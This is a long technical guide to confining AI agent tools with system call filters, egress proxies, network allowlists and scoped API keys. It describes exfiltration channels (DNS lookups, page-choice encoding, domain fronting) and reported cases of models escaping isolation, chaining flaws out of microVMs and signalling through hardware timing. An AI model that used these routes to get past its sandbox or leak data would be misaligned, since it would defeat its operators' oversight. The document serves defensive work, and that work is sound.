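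The developers of runc, the program that starts Docker's containers, debated how filters should handle unknown calls in *seccomp filter should return ENOSYS for unknown syscalls*. One participant preferred a list of blocked calls, even if it let new calls through. Others replied that refusing unknown calls was right and only the error number was wrong, since a filter that returns "no such call" imitates an older kernel, which well-written programs can handle. Runc adopted a rule of thumb that if a call's number is higher than any in the profile, the call is probably newer than the profile, so runc returns "no such call". The rule missed `clone3` because the profile already included calls with higher numbers.

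The imitation argument seems right for security as well as convenience, because people may weaken the sandbox when a filter breaks their work. Project notes linked to these two discussions mention two workarounds: switching the filter off, and running the container in Docker's privileged mode, which also removes most of its other restrictions. Some of the notes list a newer Docker release as the fix, but at least one project ran its container in privileged mode to get past the error. Someone who wants a build to finish will generally use whatever workaround succeeds, and an agent might propose it just as readily.

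An allowlist can also break when it is moved to another processor architecture, because calls have different numbers on different architectures and some exist on only one. On IBM's s390 processors, the flags of `clone` are in the second argument instead of the first, so Docker's profile needs a separate `clone` entry for s390. The error number for "no such call" is 38 on most processors but 89 on MIPS. A filter tested on an ARM laptop will therefore differ somewhat from the one that runs on an Intel server.

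### Paths, addresses and the race between checking and use

The documentation agent's policy allows the file tool to write to the README but not to the source code. A system call filter cannot enforce this policy. When a program opens a file with `openat`, the second argument is the memory address of the path, and the filter cannot read the path stored there. It can read the flags that distinguish reading from writing, because they are passed as a plain number, so it could forbid all writing but not writing to a particular file.

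For the same reason, a filter can't check network destinations. `connect` takes the memory address of a record that holds the numeric internet address and port. The record doesn't include the host name, since the program has normally looked it up beforehand.

By design, the BPF programs used as seccomp filters cannot follow memory addresses. They check only the numbers in each system call's record, which another thread cannot change. This prevents a race between checking and use, often abbreviated TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"). Suppose a monitor instead pauses the file tool whenever it opens a file, reads the path from the tool's memory, finds `README.md` and approves the call. The kernel then reads the path again to open the file. Between the two reads, another thread in the tool can overwrite the path, so the kernel opens a file the monitor did not approve. Wang and Zheng, who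 designed their agent sandbox to avoid such races, credit Tal Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) with cataloguing them for tools that intercept system calls.

On April 29, 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the kernel's cryptography interface that affected kernels going back to around 2017. An ordinary program could use it to gain administrator rights, and a program in a container could use it to affect the host and other containers. The exploit required only permission to create one type of socket, which Docker's default profile granted. Many Linux distributions had no corrected kernel ready, so Docker (2026) changed its profile to block that socket type.

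Programs can also create sockets without calling `socket`. An older call, `socketcall`, combines many networking calls and takes its real arguments from memory, so a filter cannot check what type of socket a program is requesting. Cormack had withdrawn an earlier set of Docker's socket restrictions for this reason in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"*, and advised users who wanted the restrictions to block every 32-bit call. This time Docker blocked `socketcall` completely, assuming that only old programs still used it. That broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including Wine, the SteamCMD game-server tool and every Go program compiled for 32-bit Intel processors.

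Docker's next release allowed `socketcall` again and moved the restriction to AppArmor and SELinux, two systems for mandatory access rules inside the kernel. They check at the moment the kernel creates the socket, when its type is known regardless of which call asked for it. Docker kept the filter rule for `socket` as an extra layer. On a host with neither AppArmor nor SELinux, the path through `socketcall` stays open until somebody updates the kernel. (Docker's documentation still lists `socketcall` among the blocked calls, so a reader who relied on that list would overestimate the protection.)

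The kernel documentation states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." It recommends combining a filter with other kernel mechanisms, such as AppArmor-style access rules.

### Passing the decision to a supervisor

Since Linux 5.0, a filter can pass a decision to another program by returning the notify verdict. The kernel then suspends the tool's thread before running the call. A supervisor process outside the filter receives a message with the call number, the arguments, the thread's identity and a unique request ID. Unlike the filter, the supervisor can read the path or address from the tool's memory if it has permission.

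*seccomp_unotify(2)*, the manual page for this feature, illustrates the possible responses with an example that supervises `mkdir`, the call that creates a directory. If the requested path starts with `/tmp/`, the supervisor creates the directory itself and reports the result to the program. If the path is relative to the current directory, the supervisor tells the kernel to let the program's call proceed. For any other path, it returns an error.

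If the supervisor tells the kernel to run the original call, the race returns, because the kernel reads the path from the program's memory after the supervisor has approved it. The manual page, *seccomp_unotify.2*, therefore warns that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added this warning after a report from Jann Horn of Google. The feature is intended to let a container manager with more rights than the container perform a harmless privileged action on the container's behalf, such as mounting a disk. The kernel's normal checks still apply to every call the manager lets through.

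Wang and Zheng do use notification for security. To avoid the race, their supervisor copies the network address once, checks the copy, and connects the tool's socket to that copied address itself, through a duplicate of the socket. The kernel therefore never rereads the tool's version of the address. The tool has to call `execve` itself, so the supervisor first freezes every thread and process that could alter the arguments, and refuses the call if it cannot freeze them. Landlock still handles file paths, which it checks in the kernel.

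The manual's wording is broader than its argument supports, since the race it describes arises only when the supervisor lets the original call continue. But supervisors are easy to get wrong in other ways. A signal can interrupt the suspended call, and the tool's memory may then hold something else. The tool can also exit, and an unrelated process can receive its process ID. The supervisor therefore has to confirm that the request is still live after every read and before acting on the result. Anyone who relies on a supervisor should also keep a mount or a Landlock rule underneath it, so that a supervisor mistake does not expose the developer's whole disk.

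### Learning which calls a tool needs

Tool developers rarely know which system calls their programs make. To find out, they can load a filter that uses the log verdict to allow and record every call, run the tool through its normal work, and turn the record into an allowlist. The kernel documentation recommends this over building the list by trial and error. Datadog Security Labs' *container security fundamentals part 6* points to Inspektor Gadget, which automates much of this process. *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp*, a tutorial for the container manager Kubernetes, includes both an auditing profile and a fine-grained one.

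A profile made this way covers only the system calls made during the recording. According to the manual, a filter can cause failures in rarely used parts of a program, which tests are unlikely to reach. For example, a file tool might make an unusual call only when the disk is full, and then fail while handling that error. The recording also has to come from a trustworthy run, because if the tool was already doing something it shouldn't, the profile will permit that too.

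Recording system calls works well for the file tool, since an hour of representative use might reveal nearly every call it needs. Bhardwaj's objection about open-ended agents still applies, because past recordings are a poor guide to the commands a model will run later.

### What filtering costs

Every system call passes through the filter, but Wang and Zheng measured little slowdown. They tested their complete sandbox, which combines Landlock, a filter and a supervisor, so their figures are an upper limit for the filter's share on their workstation. The sandbox added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command. Redis, an in-memory database that makes many small network calls, handled 75,200 write requests per second inside the sandbox and 75,500 outside. Reads were slightly faster inside, at 74,200 per second against 73,900, so differences of this size are noise.

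Calls that go to the supervisor take longer because the kernel has to suspend the tool and wake another process. When two sandboxed programs exchanged a short message and a reply, supervision raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, adding about 17 microseconds to each of the two sends. Wang and Zheng estimate that a request to a language model takes between 0.1 and 10 seconds, so the delay would not be noticeable there. It could add up in a large build if the supervisor had to approve every file the compiler opens.

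Performance is therefore a weak reason to avoid a fixed filter. The real cost is the work of maintaining the list.

### Filters around coding agents

In sandboxes for coding agents, filters mostly handle what other layers handle poorly. Claude Code can run its shell commands in a sandbox, for which Anthropic offers an optional seccomp filter on Linux. The filter blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. The program that holds a developer's unlocked SSH keys and Docker's background service both listen on such sockets.

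The filter must block all Unix sockets or none, because a named socket's path is in memory, which the filter cannot read. Claude Code has a setting that opens every Unix socket to sandboxed commands. On Windows, the sandbox runs inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem, where commands start Windows programs through a Unix socket. Without the filter, a sandboxed command can therefore launch programs on the Windows side. Some machines need the filter installed separately, so it is worth checking that it is present.

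Wang and Zheng chose a denylist for their filter, against the manual's general advice. Landlock denies access to files and TCP ports by default in their sandbox, so the filter only has to block dangerous calls that Landlock doesn't cover. Python, `make`, Node.js and the test runner `pytest` ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories. This is a sensible compromise for a shell tool, though the denylist will need to be reviewed each time Linux adds a call that Landlock doesn't restrict.

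The documentation agent's file tool can have a much tighter filter. The tool doesn't need a network, so its allowlist can omit `socket` and all other networking calls. The filter can also refuse every 32-bit call, as Cormack advised, because the tool is a 64-bit program. Together, these two rules would have blocked Copy Fail before anyone discovered it, while Docker's default profile allowed the necessary socket on vulnerable kernels for years. This is the best argument for writing a separate filter for each tool, and it grows stronger as models get better at finding kernel flaws. The tool would still be exposed to flaws in the calls its filter allows, such as those that read files.

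Stopping the file tool from starting other programs is harder than the policy suggests, because a filter that blocks `execve` before the tool starts also prevents the tool itself from starting, as the manual's `whoami` example shows. The tool can load a second filter once it is running. This protects a benign tool against later misuse, but a malicious tool would skip the step. Any program the malicious tool starts would still inherit its filter and mounts, which limits the damage.

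The web-fetch tool needs sockets, so its filter can allow the types that carry internet traffic and block the rest, including the cryptography interface and Unix domain sockets. Once the tool has an internet socket, however, the filter cannot distinguish a connection to the documentation site from one to an attacker's server.

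## Network allowlists

The documentation agent's web-fetch tool needs to reach only one website. A network allowlist, which is a list of permitted destinations, can restrict the tool to that site, while containers, Landlock and system call filters cannot. A checkpoint on the way out of the sandbox blocks traffic to any destination not on the list. Designs differ mostly in how much of each request the checkpoint can read.

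### What the checkpoint can read

Suppose the tool fetches the page `https://docs.example.org/v2/auth`. It first looks up the site's numeric address by sending the name `docs.example.org` to a Domain Name System (DNS) server. It then opens a TCP connection to that address on port 443. Next, the tool and the site set up encryption with TLS, which `https` requires. After that, the tool sends the HTTP request, which contains a method (`GET` to read, `POST` to submit), the path `/v2/auth`, headers that may include a password or token, and sometimes a body of data.

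A firewall in the host's kernel can check the address and port of every packet that leaves the sandbox. The check covers all programs and protocols, takes very little time, and works whether or not the tool cooperates. But many websites use content delivery networks, companies whose servers hold copies of their customers' sites. These networks put large numbers of unrelated sites behind the same addresses, so the firewall cannot tell those sites apart.

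Address rules work best with a single, stable destination. Puck is a programming library for agents, and its documentation describes a sandbox design in which a firewall rule lets a virtual machine reach only a proxy, and the proxy controls which sites are contacted. The rule belongs on the host, where the guest's kernel can't change it.

An egress proxy is a relay that runs outside the sandbox, and all outgoing traffic has to pass through it. To reach an encrypted site, the tool first sends the proxy a short unencrypted request that names the host and port. If the host is on the allowlist, the proxy opens the connection and copies encrypted data in both directions. It can permit one site and refuse another at the same IP address, but it can't distinguish between pages or actions on a permitted site.

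Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, gives a sample list for OpenAI's command-line coding agent:

```
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
"*.github.com" = "allow"
"**.googleapis.com" = "allow"
"*" = "deny"
```

The last line blocks everything the others don't permit. The asterisks usually get too little attention. The one in the third line allows access to Google's file storage service as well as its other APIs, and anyone with an account can receive files there.

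For finer control, the proxy has to read the HTTP request. The developer zdavison built a proxy for Claude Code that permits only paths under `/repos/` and `/graphql` on GitHub's API. This is narrower than permitting the whole host, but GraphQL clients send both queries and changes to the same path, so a rule that separates reading from writing would have to examine the request body as well as the path.

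Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that checks more than where traffic is going. In the hosted version of Claude Code, all traffic from the version-control program git passes through this proxy, which checks, for example, that the agent pushes changes only to the branch the user configured. These checks were written specifically for git and do not work for other services.

| Level | Where the check happens | What it can tell apart | Main cost |
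|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | Firewall in the host's kernel | Numeric addresses, ports and protocols | Keeping the addresses current |
| Host name | Egress proxy | Sites, even at a shared address | An extra relay that programs must be able to use |
| HTTP method and path | Egress proxy that can read the request | Reading from submitting, and one part of a site from another | Decryption, and separate rules for each service |

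### Looking names up once or at every connection

People write network policies using domain names, but firewalls filter by IP address. The simple solution is to look up each permitted name when the sandbox starts and write the resulting addresses into the firewall as fixed rules. AgentBound also enforces its network permissions with firewall rules. The running tool then needs no name server, and there is no proxy for an attacker to exploit.

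The addresses on the list go out of date. Some sites change theirs every few minutes, and large sites give different addresses to different computers. A long session can therefore lose access to a site it is supposed to reach, and an operator who is tired of repairing the list may permit a whole range of addresses. The list can also permit too much, which is harder to notice. If a site gives up an address, its hosting company may assign it to another customer, and the firewall will still permit it.

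A proxy avoids this by checking the name and then looking up the address for each new connection, so the sandbox doesn't need access to DNS. However, a proxy adds some delay, causes trouble for software that cannot use one, and is another program that has to be free of flaws. Anthropic calls the overhead of Claude Code's sandbox minimal but gives no figure. The delay is unlikely to matter for web pages, since Wang and Zheng's supervisor, a different kind of local check, added little time to each message.

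The sensible arrangement for the web-fetch tool is to check domain names at a proxy and use an address rule that allows connections only to that proxy. The address rule never needs updating because it has no other entries.

### One request through sandbox-runtime

Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands uses sandbox-runtime, an open-source package that Anthropic also offers for confining other agents and MCP servers. On Linux, the agent might run `curl`, a common download program, to fetch the documentation page.

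1. The command starts without any direct connection to the outside. Environment variables direct its web traffic to a port inside the sandbox.
2. `curl` connects to that port and asks for `docs.example.org` on port 443. A small relay program, `socat`, copies the request into a Unix domain socket that leads out of the sandbox.
3. The proxy at the other end of the socket reads the host name and compares it with the permitted domains.
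4. If the name is on the list, the proxy connects to the site and begins copying data. If not, it normally asks the user, though an administrator can make it refuse automatically.
5. `curl` and the site set up TLS through the proxy, and `curl` checks the site's certificate as usual.

A program can ignore the environment variables, but it then has no network access. The optional seccomp filter on Unix domain sockets doesn't break this path, because the relay starts before the filter takes effect and `curl` only makes an ordinary local connection. On macOS, according to Agentic AI's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime*, the traffic reaches the proxies through local ports instead of Unix sockets.

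This allowlist covers only shell commands. Anthropic notes that it does not limit Claude Code's built-in web-fetch tool, which follows separate permission rules, or MCP servers on the user's machine, which run with the user's full access. A developer who wants one boundary around all of them has to run Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or sandbox-runtime. The allowlist also gives no protection if `socat` is missing, because Claude Code then runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has set it to exit instead.

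When the allowlist blocks a command, Claude Code reports the refused host to the model, which may request a retry outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve this, but a rule that pre-approves every `curl` command also approves the retry, in effect exempting `curl` from the allowlist. Strict mode prevents this by disabling these retries.

Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. With fewer prompts, people should be able to pay more attention to each one. But a hurried approval of a new domain can last much longer than a hurried approval of a single command, because the user can add the domain to the allowlist permanently.

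The proxy and the code that sets it up can have bugs. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes one, since fixed, in which the package did not properly enforce the network limit if the policy allowed no domains. The strictest possible policy was therefore weaker than one that allowed a single domain. Checking that permitted requests work would not reveal this bug, so a test of an allowlist also needs to include requests that it should block.

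### Encrypted traffic

Sandbox-runtime's built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic. It can identify which host the tool named, how much data passed and when, but not the path, method or contents. It therefore treats downloading a manual from a site and uploading a company's source code to it as the same kind of connection.

Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can give an attacker a way to take data out of the sandbox. The proxy also relies on the domain name that the tool supplies, and it cannot confirm that the encrypted request is for the same site. Where one provider serves many sites, hostile code may be able to name a permitted site and reach another, a technique known as domain fronting.

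To close this gap, a proxy has to end the tool's encrypted connection itself and open a second one to the site. The tool would normally reject the connection to the proxy, because the proxy doesn't have the certificate that proves the site's identity. The operator therefore sets up a private certificate authority, which issues certificates, and installs the authority's certificate in the sandbox so that programs there trust it. The proxy can then produce a certificate for `docs.example.org` on demand, decrypt the request, check it and encrypt it again for the real site. Claude Code lets users replace its built-in proxy with one of this kind.

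Inspection has drawbacks beyond the work of setting it up. The proxy handles every password, token and private document in readable form, so careless logging can store secrets. Anyone who obtains the certificate authority's private key can impersonate any site to programs that trust that authority, which is a good reason to install its certificate only inside the sandbox and not on the whole computer. Those programs can no longer check the real site's certificate, so the proxy must do it, and if it does this badly, the connection is less safe than it was without inspection. Some programs accept only a particular certificate for their own service and will stop working.

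Puck's design doesn't use a private certificate authority. The sandbox sends its proxy an unencrypted request containing the full URL, and the proxy makes the encrypted request to the site. The proxy can still read all the traffic, but no program has to accept a substitute certificate. This works well for a small web-fetch tool whose developer can change how it makes requests, but much less well for a shell, where the agent may run dozens of programs built to contact sites directly.

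Inspection seems worthwhile when an allowed site accepts contributions from strangers and the operator has a specific rule to enforce, such as "read only" or "this repository only". Without such a rule, the operator takes on the same exposure but gains only longer logs.

### The web-fetch tool and its one site

The documentation agent's user approved one site for the web-fetch tool. The tool's container can reach only the proxy, and the proxy allows connections only to `docs.example.org` on port 443. In a stricter version, the proxy also reads requests, allowing only `GET` requests under `/v2/` and refusing any with a query (the part of a web address after a question mark, which often carries search terms).

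| What the tool tries | Host name only | Method and path too |
|---|---|---|
| Read `/v2/auth` on the documentation site | Allowed | Allowed |
| Contact an attacker's server | Refused | Refused |
| Follow a link to images on another host | Refused | Refused |
| Send source code as a search on the documentation site | Allowed | Refused |
| Submit source code through the site's feedback form | Allowed | Refused |

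The second row is the attack from the poisoned tool description, and the simpler proxy is enough to stop it. The third row shows how allowlists grow in practice. Many sites keep images and scripts on a content delivery network, so pages load incomplete and users tend to allow that host too. If anyone can open an account and serve files from the host, the allowlist now includes locations an attacker can control. The documentation agent needs only text, so its user is better off without the images.

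In the two rows about sending source code, the code goes to the operator of the documentation site, so the risk is lower than it looks. An attacker can get the code only by reading the site's records, or if the site publishes what visitors submit. Many documentation sites have public comments or an attached forum, though, and a user who approves a site because its manuals are good may not think to check for these.

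Even the stricter rule leaves a narrow channel for leaking data, because the agent's choice of page carries information. If the site has 1,024 pages, each request can convey log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to anyone who sees the site's access records. Leaking a 256-bit key would take 26 requests, which might look like ordinary reading. A megabyte of source code is about 8 million bits and would take about 800,000 requests. A limit on the number of requests therefore protects the code well but does little to protect a key, so the key has to be kept where the agent can't read it.

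### Name lookups and permitted services

DNS lookups are easy to overlook, but they can carry data out of a sandbox because each one is a message to another computer. If a name server has no stored answer, it forwards the query towards a server that the domain's owner controls. The tool chooses the name it looks up, so it can put data in the name, and the owner receives it. A firewall that blocks every web connection but allows lookups can therefore still let data out. Both of the designs above can avoid this. The proxy can look up a name only after approving it, and a sandbox with fixed addresses can read them from a file.

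Every service on the allowlist is part of the sandbox's security boundary. A package registry, which supplies software libraries, may fetch files from elsewhere at the tool's request, and a shared build server may have internet access that the sandbox lacks. An attacker who takes control of such a service from inside the sandbox can use whatever connections it has. The allowlist doesn't block this use, because the tool's traffic still goes only to a permitted destination. The egress proxy is the clearest example, because it must itself have the network access it restricts.

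### OpenAI's change from filtered access to stored pages

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports in general terms that in July 2026, models in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The design changes that followed are some of the best available evidence on network limits, since few organisations have had to enforce such limits against models this capable.

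For higher-risk work, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) requires that compromising one workload, or one service that supports it, not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. It reports "great cost and delays" to its research.

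The rule is a useful test for smaller systems. On a developer's laptop, sandbox-runtime's proxy is an ordinary program with an open connection to the internet, so one serious flaw in it would be enough to bypass the allowlist. A separate firewall that limited the proxy to the permitted sites would pass the test, though someone would have to keep its list of addresses current. Few people would do this for the documentation agent, but an organisation that runs strangers' code all day might.

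On September 20, an in-house OpenAI model got online during training through a misconfigured DNS server, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI paused its most advanced training until October 1. The company had announced a rule against models getting online during training a month earlier, but had described its new requirements as only partly in place. One faulty service was apparently enough to give the model access, which supports treating name lookup as part of the boundary.

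In October OpenAI stopped using filtering for this purpose. Its most advanced models now search and browse a stored copy of the web during training, as *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) also reports. A stored copy removes the weaknesses that an allowlist leaves at permitted sites, because there are no forms to submit and no outside operator receives the requests. It doesn't protect against misleading text or injected instructions already in the pages, and the service that holds the copy must still be secure. Some outside connections also remain because OpenAI needs them to run its tests and let people monitor them.

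OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company tested the new boundary with its strongest models. Constantin reports that teams of agents used hundreds of billions of tokens trying to get online, cross internal boundaries and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Some combined several flaws to escape from microVMs. Others signaled between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI sent fixes to gVisor, the Linux kernel, the project underlying Docker, and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines.

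OpenAI concluded that the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws that it doesn't know about. The first conclusion is the company's judgement of its own defences, so it is easier to discount than the escapes themselves. A microVM is still a reasonable choice, since the agents needed several flaws in a row and had an enormous budget, but the escapes make it unwise to place an unrestricted network just outside one.

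By November, the design included a response to breaches. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* relays OpenAI's account that its system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet. If the control system itself becomes unavailable, the models' output stops. Claude Code, by default, keeps running when its sandbox can't start. The difference is understandable, since developers may uninstall a tool that won't start, but it means a missing package removes the boundary with only a warning.

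Constantin reports that Anthropic made a similar change on October 9, when it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Training and testing can use old pages because nothing outside them depends on the results, but a coding agent still needs live access to install current packages and push its work to a real repository. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI's employees can still use models with internet access once the models pass further tests. The documentation agent is closer to the training case. If the manual rarely changes, its user could download the relevant pages beforehand, mount them read-only and give the web-fetch tool no network access.

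### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic holds that a sandbox is effective only if it limits both file and network access. One half of the argument is that data can be stolen when an agent has both access to private data and a way to send it out, which are two parts of Willison's trifecta. This risk matters in Claude Code because a sandboxed command can by default read most of the computer, including files far outside the project. Unless the user also restricts reading, the network allowlist is often the only thing that prevents those files from being sent out.

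A sandboxed command that can write anywhere can get around the allowlist by changing a file that programs outside the sandbox later use. Anthropic's examples are shell startup files, programs the user runs by name, and Claude Code's own settings. This can happen even if an administrator locks the list of permitted domains, because the lock applies only inside the sandbox.

Claude Code has a setting that turns off the file limits but keeps the network limits. Anthropic recommends it only for work that the user trusts not to widen its own access. Claude Code ignores the setting when it comes from a project's own files, so that a downloaded repository can't turn off the file limits.

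The read-only rule on the source code also limits the documentation agent's network access. The developer will later run that code with an unrestricted connection, so an agent that could edit it could add requests to hosts outside its allowlist.

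## API-scoped keys

The documentation agent has needed no password so far, because the source code is on the developer's disk and the manual is public. Suppose the code is instead in a private repository on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The agent then needs a repository tool that fetches files through GitHub's application programming interface (API), the set of requests a service accepts from programs. GitHub returns a private file only if the request includes a credential.

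An API-scoped key is a credential that a service accepts only for specified operations, resources and periods. The service enforces these limits on its own servers, so a tool can't loosen them by breaking out of its sandbox.

### What the service checks

Most keys of this kind are bearer tokens, strings of characters that work for anyone who sends them. A thief can use a stolen token just as its owner could, until it expires or someone revokes it. Many tokens contain a short record like this one, with the issuer's digital signature attached:

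```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

The first line names the issuer, the server that created the token. The service accepts tokens only from issuers it trusts, and the signature shows whether anyone has altered the record. The second line is the audience, the service that should accept the token. The scope labels the permitted operations. The last number is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here noon UTC on December 5, 2026. If any of the four is wrong, the service refuses the request. Other tokens are random strings that the service uses to look up the same facts in its own records.

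The audience is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose an agent uses a weather service and a file store that belong to different companies but trust the same issuer. If the file store didn't check the audience, the weather company could send it the token it received from the agent and read whatever the token's scope allowed.

A scope means only what the service decides it means. `files:read` might cover one folder, or everything the user has ever uploaded.

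### OAuth in the Model Context Protocol

OAuth is a standard way for a user to give a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies it to MCP servers that agents reach over the web. An authorization server interacts with the user and issues tokens, and the MCP server checks them.

For an agent that wants to read a file through such a server, the exchange goes as follows:

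1. The agent's client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with status code 401, and its reply gives the address of a description of the server and the scope the request needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The client reads the description, which names the authorization server, and identifies itself there.
3. The client opens a browser page where the user can approve the access. Its request names the scope and, in a field called `resource`, the MCP server that will receive the token.
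4. The authorization server returns a one-time code. The client checks that the code came from the server it expected, then exchanges it for an access token.
5. The client includes the token in a header of every request it sends to the MCP server. The specification forbids putting the token in the web address, which programs often write to logs.
6. The MCP server confirms that the token is valid, covers the operation and was meant for this server. Then it runs the tool.

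The Agentic AI Foundation lists the issuer check in step 4 among the July 2026 changes. The client must do this check whenever the reply names an issuer. MCP servers must also refuse tokens meant for other services and must not forward the tokens they receive, so a server that calls GitHub on the user's behalf needs a separate GitHub token.

The audience check depends on the authorization server. Clients have to name the MCP server in the `resource` field of every token request, but Model Context Protocol states that the token is tied to that server only if the authorization server supports this. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, says that both the field and the server's audience check are still widely omitted, although the field has been mandatory since June 2025.

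If the agent later tries to write a file, the server replies with status code 403 and the missing scope, `files:write`. The client then normally requests a new token that covers the old scopes as well as the new one. This saves the user from approving the same access again, but the client's permissions grow over a long session and never shrink, contrary to least privilege. A cautious client could request a separate token for the write and discard it afterwards.

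All of this is optional. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) counted more than 21,000 MCP servers on the public internet. Of those tested with live requests, 91.8% did not use OAuth. Padilla also found 687 tools that could run shell commands and had no access controls. A server without OAuth may use another kind of key or offer only public information, so the 91.8% figure doesn't necessarily mean those servers were insecure. The unprotected shell tools are harder to explain innocently, though some of their servers were probably experiments, since 41.6% of the servers Padilla confirmed had disappeared three days later.

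Under the specification, local servers, which communicate over standard input and output, should take their credentials from the environment instead of using this procedure.

### The same requests with two GitHub tokens

GitHub offers two kinds of personal access token, classic and fine-grained. A classic token works for every repository the user can access, and its scopes are broad. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the `repo` scope grants full access to code in public and private repositories, and covers collaborators, webhooks and an organisation's team memberships. For a fine-grained token, the user picks one owner, the repositories and a level of access for each kind of data. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* includes a template for a token that can only read repository contents and expires after 45 days.

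The repository tool reads a file by sending a `GET` request to `/repos/{owner}/{repo}/contents/{path}`. A `PUT` request to the same address creates or replaces the file, and a `DELETE` request deletes it. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository contents* lists the permission each request requires. The table compares a classic token with only the `repo` scope to a fine-grained token that can read the contents of the documentation agent's repository.

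| Request | Classic token, `repo` scope | Fine-grained token, one repository, read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | Allowed | Allowed |
| Create or replace a file | Allowed | Refused |
| Delete a file | Allowed | Refused |
| Read the user's other private repositories | Allowed | Refused |
| Delete the whole repository | Refused without a further scope, `delete_repo` | Refused |
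| Read any public repository | Allowed | Allowed |

A file deleted this way can be recovered, because GitHub keeps the earlier version in the project's history. A classic token's access to other repositories is the greater danger, because an agent that only has to document one project could copy the code of every private project its user works on.

Scopes can be too coarse even in the newer system. On GitHub, writing a file and deleting one require the same permission, which applies to the whole repository. A developer who wants the agent to upload its finished README can't get a token for that file alone, although a bind mount can expose a single file on the developer's disk. The simplest solution is to give the agent a read-only token and let the developer upload the README after reading it. A proxy with rules for git could also restrict the upload, much as Anthropic's proxy restricts the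 branch.

Every fine-grained token also grants read access to all public repositories, so a token cannot prevent the agent from reading strangers' text on GitHub. A proxy can block those requests by checking the path of each one.

Some jobs require a classic token because fine-grained tokens don't support them. One is contributing to a public repository where the user is not a member, which is common in open-source work. GitHub intends to close this gap. Until it does, a developer whose agent does such work could give the agent a separate GitHub account with no access to anything private, since a token never has more rights than its owner.

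A narrow token can also confuse the agent. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* explains that GitHub returns a "not found" error when a request for a private resource lacks proper authentication, to avoid confirming that the resource exists. This is a sensible precaution, but an agent may take the error literally and look for the code elsewhere.

### When the sandbox fails

If the repository tool is malicious and escapes from its container, it can ignore the mounts and the network allowlist, but GitHub will still reject any attempt to change the code with a read-only token. Few other limits on an agent still work after the machine it runs on is compromised.

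However, the protection applies only to that token. An attacker who gains access to the developer's account may find a classic token in a settings file and use that instead. Anyone who makes a narrow token for an agent should check which broader tokens are on the same computer.

Scoped keys also help against honest mistakes, such as the attempt to delete the wrong cluster job. If the credential had covered only the user's own jobs, the cluster would have blocked the deletion of anyone else's.

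### Keys in variables and files

If a tool's key is in an environment variable, any code that runs inside the tool can read it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can read the key that connects the agent's environment to OpenAI. OpenAI has therefore limited that key to connecting environments, so it is of little use to a thief. The application's main key, which can start sessions and run models, should stay outside the agent's environment.

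OpenAI also recommends keeping long-lived credentials in a secrets manager, a service that stores keys securely. But if the operator copies a stored key into the agent's environment, the agent's code can read it there like any other variable.

Keys in files are just as exposed and easier to forget. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* notes that even a read-only mount of a code directory can reveal credentials, and lists files to remove before mounting. One is `.env`, where developers often keep database passwords. If the documentation agent's source directory contains a `.env` file, the file tool can read it even under a policy that otherwise looks strict.

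Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes MCP software that kept long-term keys in unencrypted files, often readable by every account on the computer. Examples included official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps. In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser report that the instructions for about 48% of the MCP servers they reviewed recommended insecure storage. This figure doesn't show how many users followed the instructions or lost a key.

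Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, looked for keys that developers had already published. They collected 1,899 open-source MCP servers in March 2025, discarded projects with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) and scanned the remaining 583 with SonarQube, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaw. The scan found exposed credentials in 3.6% of them, or about 21 servers, including OpenAI and Gemini keys, GitHub tokens and private keys for Google Cloud. Exposed credentials were the most common of the eight kinds of vulnerability the scan found, and 7.2% of the servers had at least one kind.

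SonarQube found no vulnerabilities in the official servers, which companies maintain for their own products. Hasan and colleagues also ran a specialised scanner on 73 servers and found possible tool poisoning in four of them (5.5%).

The 3.6% is probably a lower limit on careless handling of keys. The scan covered published code, not users' computers, which hold the files that Trail of Bits describes. It also left out the least popular projects, whose developers may be less careful. However, the sample dates from the protocol's first months, and both its developers and their tools have changed since then.

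*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a related mistake in registries, the online catalogues of MCP servers. Some server owners misunderstood a configuration template and published their own GitHub tokens in it. Anyone who finds such a token may be able to change the server's tool descriptions for all its users, which a read-only token would not allow.

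### Short-lived tokens

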